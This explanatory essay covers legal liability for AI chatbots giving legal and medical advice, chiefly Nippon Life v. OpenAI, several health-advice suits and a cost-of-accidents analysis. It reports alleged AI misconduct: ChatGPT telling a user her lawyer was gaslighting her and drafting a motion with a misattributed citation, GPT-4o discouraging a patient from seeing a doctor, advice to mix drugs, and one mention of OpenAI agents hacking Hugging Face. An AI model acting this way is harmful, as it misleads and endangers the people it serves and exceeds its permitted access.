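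The chairs also write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 supports this claim, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months on a broader set of tests does not. A difference of a month or two matters less than how quickly organisations fix their software.

The report does not oppose open weights as such, and its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. In the House Select Committee on China's earlier statement, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, the committees argued that companies and cyber defenders should not have to choose between expensive or restricted US models and Chinese open ones.

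Most of the chairs' concerns are about businesses, which keep records of their software and can replace a supplier. Another recommendation, headed "Know What Is Running", suits an organisation with a technology department. It would not affect someone who downloads a model at home, and a stronger American open model would give that person another option. American developers might filter and test their models more carefully than Zhipu did, but people looking for the weakest safeguards could still download GLM-5.3.

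## Who answers for the harm, the amateur or the AI company?

Someone harmed by an amateur's use of AI can sue the amateur, whether the model ran on a company's server or on a home computer. Negligence law applies whether or not the user holds a professional licence. The injured person generally has to show that the user failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Inexperience is a poor defence. England's Court of Appeal held in 1971 that a learner driver must meet the same standard as a competent one, and a court is unlikely to be more lenient with someone who rewires a neighbour's kitchen on a chatbot's instructions.

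Collecting money from an amateur is harder than winning a judgment. Many lawyers carry insurance for the financial losses they cause, but an amateur's home insurance mostly covers injuries and property damage, and it excludes deliberate harm. If a self-represented litigant costs an opponent $50,000 in legal fees, the opponent may win a judgment that the litigant can never pay.

People harmed by a court filing face another obstacle, because the law shields statements made in a lawsuit from most later claims. The opposing party's main remedy is to ask the judge for sanctions. Some claimants therefore sue the AI company instead.

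### A settlement challenged with ChatGPT

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March. No court has tested most of the complaint's allegations.

Graciela Dela Torre, whose employer had a disability policy with Nippon, claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer counted as disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon made a payment, she gave up all further claims about the policy, and the court permanently dismissed the case.

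A year later, she told her lawyer she thought the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and reminded her that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that he was, so she fired her lawyers and asked the chatbot how to undo the settlement.

ChatGPT then allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets federal judges reopen a finished case on limited grounds. The rule is real, but one of the motion's arguments relied on a clause about misconduct by the opposing party, even though it accused Dela Torre's own lawyer of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page. A litigant who only checked that the rule existed would have missed this mismatch, which a lawyer would probably have noticed.

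The court refused to reopen the case in February 2025. It held that the settlement was valid and that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon lists 30 further filings in the first case and 57 in the second, and puts its costs at about $300,000.

Nippon's inference that ChatGPT wrote these papers rests partly on their style, which included scales-of-justice symbols next to headings. One paper cites *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision. Nippon says no such case exists, but *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011. That case also concerned arbitration, but it was a consumer case and not about disability insurance. ChatGPT apparently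 gave a real case the wrong court, date and subject, which is harder for an amateur to catch than a wholly invented name.

Nippon makes three legal claims against OpenAI:

| Claim | What Nippon has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it | Whether OpenAI knew or intended anything about this particular contract |
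| Abuse of process | Dela Torre used the courts for an improper purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | Whether a company knowingly helps when its software answers automatically |
| Unauthorised practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | Whether a chatbot's answers count as practice, and whether an opponent can sue over them |

Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) points out that Nippon did not name Dela Torre as a defendant.

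### OpenAI's reply

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Dela Torre "was entitled to represent herself" and to use ChatGPT to help her do so, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. In OpenAI's view, she is responsible for her arguments, and the judge in her own cases was the right person to deal with them. In July, OpenAI added that the legal protection for conduct in lawsuits bars Nippon's claims, as reported in Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026).

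OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT predicts likely words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of inconsistency because it also praises ChatGPT for helping people who represent themselves. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a book of legal forms helps people without knowing anything about them. The comparison gives OpenAI only limited support, though, because a form book cannot read a lawyer's letter and conclude that the lawyer is manipulating his client.

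In response, Nippon focused on OpenAI instead of ChatGPT. According to Kalish, Nippon argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability law, showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. In August, Nippon asked to file a further brief about OpenAI's AI agents hacking into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. According to Mealey's' *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (2026), Nippon thinks this description contradicts the claim that ChatGPT is merely a tool.

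The argument that OpenAI intended Dela Torre to break her settlement looks weak to me. Persistent behaviour by AI agents in one incident does not show that intent, and automated monitoring does not show that anyone at the company knew about the settlement. The complaint names nobody who had read her chats.

Product liability fits the facts better because it depends on how a company designed its product and does not require the claimant to prove intent. Eran Kahana, a lawyer quoted in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), argues that what matters is what a system "is built to refuse", and that OpenAI built no such refusals into ChatGPT. But Nippon's complaint contains no product liability claim, and Illinois generally does not allow one for purely financial losses such as legal fees.

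The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026. So far, the only findings are against Dela Torre in her own case.

### Why people may represent themselves but not a friend

In the mid-1800s, several US states let almost anyone practise law. In 1842, New Hampshire opened the profession to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's 1851 constitution opened it to every voter. Illinois required lawyers to be licensed, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a legal brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court said the licensing law protected the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

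The same reasoning explains why people may represent themselves. Self-represented litigants risk their own cases and know they have no training. Someone who relies on an unlicensed adviser may not be able to tell whether the adviser is any good. Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave her would clearly have broken the law.

In Illinois, the nineteenth-century Attorney Act forbids unlicensed people to practise law, and a 1917 act forbids corporations to provide legal services. The 1917 act seems the obvious one to use against OpenAI, but Nippon relied on the Attorney Act. The judge may therefore have to decide whether its rule about a "person" practising law covers a company whose software drafts the documents. A ruling for OpenAI on that point would not necessarily settle how the 1917 act applies.

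Earlier software cases offer only partial guidance. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a Missouri federal court let customers pursue a claim that a document-preparation website had practised law without a licence, reasoning that the service was essentially the same whether done by computer program or with pen and paper. But LegalZoom's employees reviewed the documents, while nobody at OpenAI reviews a litigant's motion before ChatGPT delivers it. In Illinois, another federal judge dismissed a law firm's suit against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the firm had not adequately alleged any harm to itself (ABA Journal's *Judge tosses UPL suit against 'robot lawyer' DoNotPay*). Nippon can avoid that problem by pointing to its legal bills.

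Nippon's bigger problem is that licensing laws mainly protect clients from bad advisers, and Nippon was the client's opponent. Dela Torre, whom those laws should protect, opposes Nippon's claim, complaining in a court filing quoted by Bayles that it "targets a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me".

### When the user gets hurt

Suits over health advice avoid this problem because the claimants are users or their families. Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that he spent months asking GPT-4o about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that it told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner. He says it advised him to seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes.

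*A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) adds that the chatbot at first recommended a doctor but stopped doing so over time. It allegedly told Winters that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". In July 2025 he went to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. Sitting still for long periods raises the risk of such clots, so if the allegations are true, the advice may have both contributed to the illness and delayed treatment.

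An earlier suit, from May 2026, concerns Samuel Nelson, a college student who died in 2025 after taking Xanax, a sedative, and kratom, a plant-based drug, with alcohol. His family alleged that ChatGPT had recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death* reports that his parents also want the court to pause the release of ChatGPT Health.

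OpenAI can argue that these claimants share the blame, but it cannot tell them to sue the user instead. In California, where both suits are, a court reduces compensation by the claimant's share of fault. If a jury held Winters 30% responsible, he would receive 70% of his losses. He would still have to prove that a reasonable company would have designed the chatbot differently, and that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

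Both suits also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, but this may add little to the claim that it was careless, because lacking a licence does not by itself hurt a patient. New York's highest court made that point in 1926, in a case about an unlicensed chiropractor, though the state later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence.

Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging that they aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state's attorney general also said that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

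A state suing over misleading marketing can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew. The state doesn't have to trace one person's illness to one answer, as Winters must, or address whether a chatbot can practise medicine. But an injured user may get nothing from such a case, because penalties usually go to the state.

### Disclaimers and a bill in New York

Since 29 October 2025, OpenAI's policies have barred people from using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Mark McCreary, a lawyer quoted by Bayles, expects the change to protect OpenAI against claims involving later litigants.

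OpenAI's ban on certain advice may protect it against claims by users, who agreed to its policies. The insurer Nippon never agreed to them, and a user cannot sign away Nippon's right to sue, just as a driver's agreement with a car maker does not bind a pedestrian hit by the car. The ban could also help a claimant argue that OpenAI foresaw the danger, particularly if ChatGPT kept giving the advice that the policies forbid.

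Disclaimers also do little to keep people from relying on wrong answers. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Winters' suit by saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". Winters presumably knew that, but a general warning does not help a user identify which of a chatbot's answers is wrong.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would bar companies that operate chatbots from letting them give substantive advice that only licensed people may give, in fields including law and medicine. People harmed by such advice could sue the company, and a notice that they were talking to a machine would not protect it. A Senate committee approved the bill in early 2026. It lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of December, when the two-year session ends.

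Under the bill, a claimant like Winters would not have to argue that old licensing laws cover software. But "substantive" could cover a lot, including telling a tenant how long they have to answer an eviction notice. A tenant who got a correct answer would have no harm to sue over, but a company that can't tell in advance which answers are correct might block them all.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

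In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed that the law place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, which reduces society's combined spending on accidents and precautions. The party who bears the cost need not be the most blameworthy, and can differ from one mistake to another by the same chatbot.

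A hypothetical chatbot drafts court filings. One draft in a hundred contains an invented citation, which causes $3,000 of harm to the people involved. A user can check a draft's citations with $10 worth of time. The provider can run an automatic check on every draft for $2 million a year. Either check catches 90% of the invented citations.

With a million filings a year, the users' checks would cost $10 million in total, so the provider's check is much cheaper. With 100,000 filings, the users' checks would cost only $1 million, so it is cheaper to leave the job to them. The answer changes at:

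provider's yearly cost ÷ cost of one user's check = $2,000,000 ÷ $10 = 200,000 filings

This assumes that every user checks, which is unrealistic. The table adds the cost of checking to the harm that remains, including a case where only three in ten users check:

| Who checks | Total cost with 1 million filings | Total cost with 100,000 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30 million | $3 million |
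| Every user | $13 million | $1.3 million |
| Three in ten users | $24.9 million | $2.49 million |
| The provider | $5 million | $2.3 million |

If only three in ten users check, the provider's check is the better choice even for the smaller service. Making users liable could persuade more of them to check, but only those who know that chatbots invent cases. A provider certainly knows this, and if it had to pay for the harm, it would install the check for both services. For the smaller service, the check would cost $2 million and save the provider $2.7 million in compensation.

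Responsibility for the harm also depends on who has the necessary information. A provider can look up whether a case exists, but it cannot know that a user has signed a settlement unless the user mentions it. The user can easily supply that fact, and a good chatbot can ask for it. Likewise, someone with a headache knows whether it came on suddenly, but may not know that this matters unless the chatbot asks.

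Calabresi's test doesn't clearly favour either side in Nippon's case. Dela Torre already had correct advice from her own lawyer, and following it would have cost her nothing. But she also allegedly told ChatGPT about the settlement, and designing the chatbot to warn people that courts rarely reopen settled cases would probably be cheap, especially since one change would reach every user in the same position. If the allegations are true, either she or OpenAI could have prevented the harm at little cost, and a rule that makes only one of them pay gives the other less reason to be careful.

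### What people without a lawyer could lose

The main objection to making AI companies liable is that they might stop helping people who have nowhere else to go. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that people ask for help 1.9 million times a year and that half of those requests are turned away for lack of resources. Nippon's complaint is about one person's lawsuits, but the order it wants could affect anyone in Illinois who asks ChatGPT about a debt or an eviction.

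David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Bayles, points out that these people often face banks, corporate landlords or the government. He wants policy makers to compare an imperfect tool with the help people would otherwise have, which may be none. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts replies that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". Both are right about some users. A chatbot that explains a court form is better than no help, but it does harm if it persuades a client to ignore a good lawyer.

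Liability could drive a provider away if preventing and paying for harm costs more than the service earns. In the worked example, suppose the larger service earns $3 per filing, or $3 million a year, and each filing is worth $50 to the person who makes it. If the provider has to pay for all the harm, the automatic check and the remaining claims cost it $5 million a year, so it loses money and may close the service. Users would then lose $50 million worth of help a year, far more than the $3 million of harm that gets past the check.

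A negligence rule, under which the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, avoids this result. The provider spends $2 million on the check, keeps $1 million and stays in business. The opponents, courts and users affected by the remaining errors bear the $3 million, which seems unfair to opponents, who had no say in the choice of chatbot. A provider that charges users could instead accept full liability and raise its price by a little over $2 a filing. A free service cannot pass on the cost, and people who cannot afford a lawyer are more likely to use a free one.

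The objection is therefore strong against strict liability for every wrong answer and against a broad ban like the one Nippon seeks, but much weaker against a duty to take specific, inexpensive precautions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), by two practising lawyers, argues that AI providers "free ride" on the legal profession because they face neither malpractice claims nor disbarment. A duty of reasonable care would address much of that complaint without requiring a chatbot to meet the standard expected of a lawyer.

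Kahana expects the Nippon case to force courts and regulators to define a safe harbour, a set of conditions that would protect an AI company from claims of unauthorised practice. Neither Congress nor the ABA has produced one. The conditions could include looking up every citation, asking about earlier settlements and court orders before drafting, and referring people to legal aid. A company that met them could help a tenant without risking being sued for lacking a licence, but it would still have to pay damages if it ran the checks carelessly.

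Such conditions would work best for hosted chatbots, where the company can keep the checks running. Someone who removes the checks from an open-weight model and then files an invented case is better placed than the developer to prevent the harm, because the developer no longer controls that copy.
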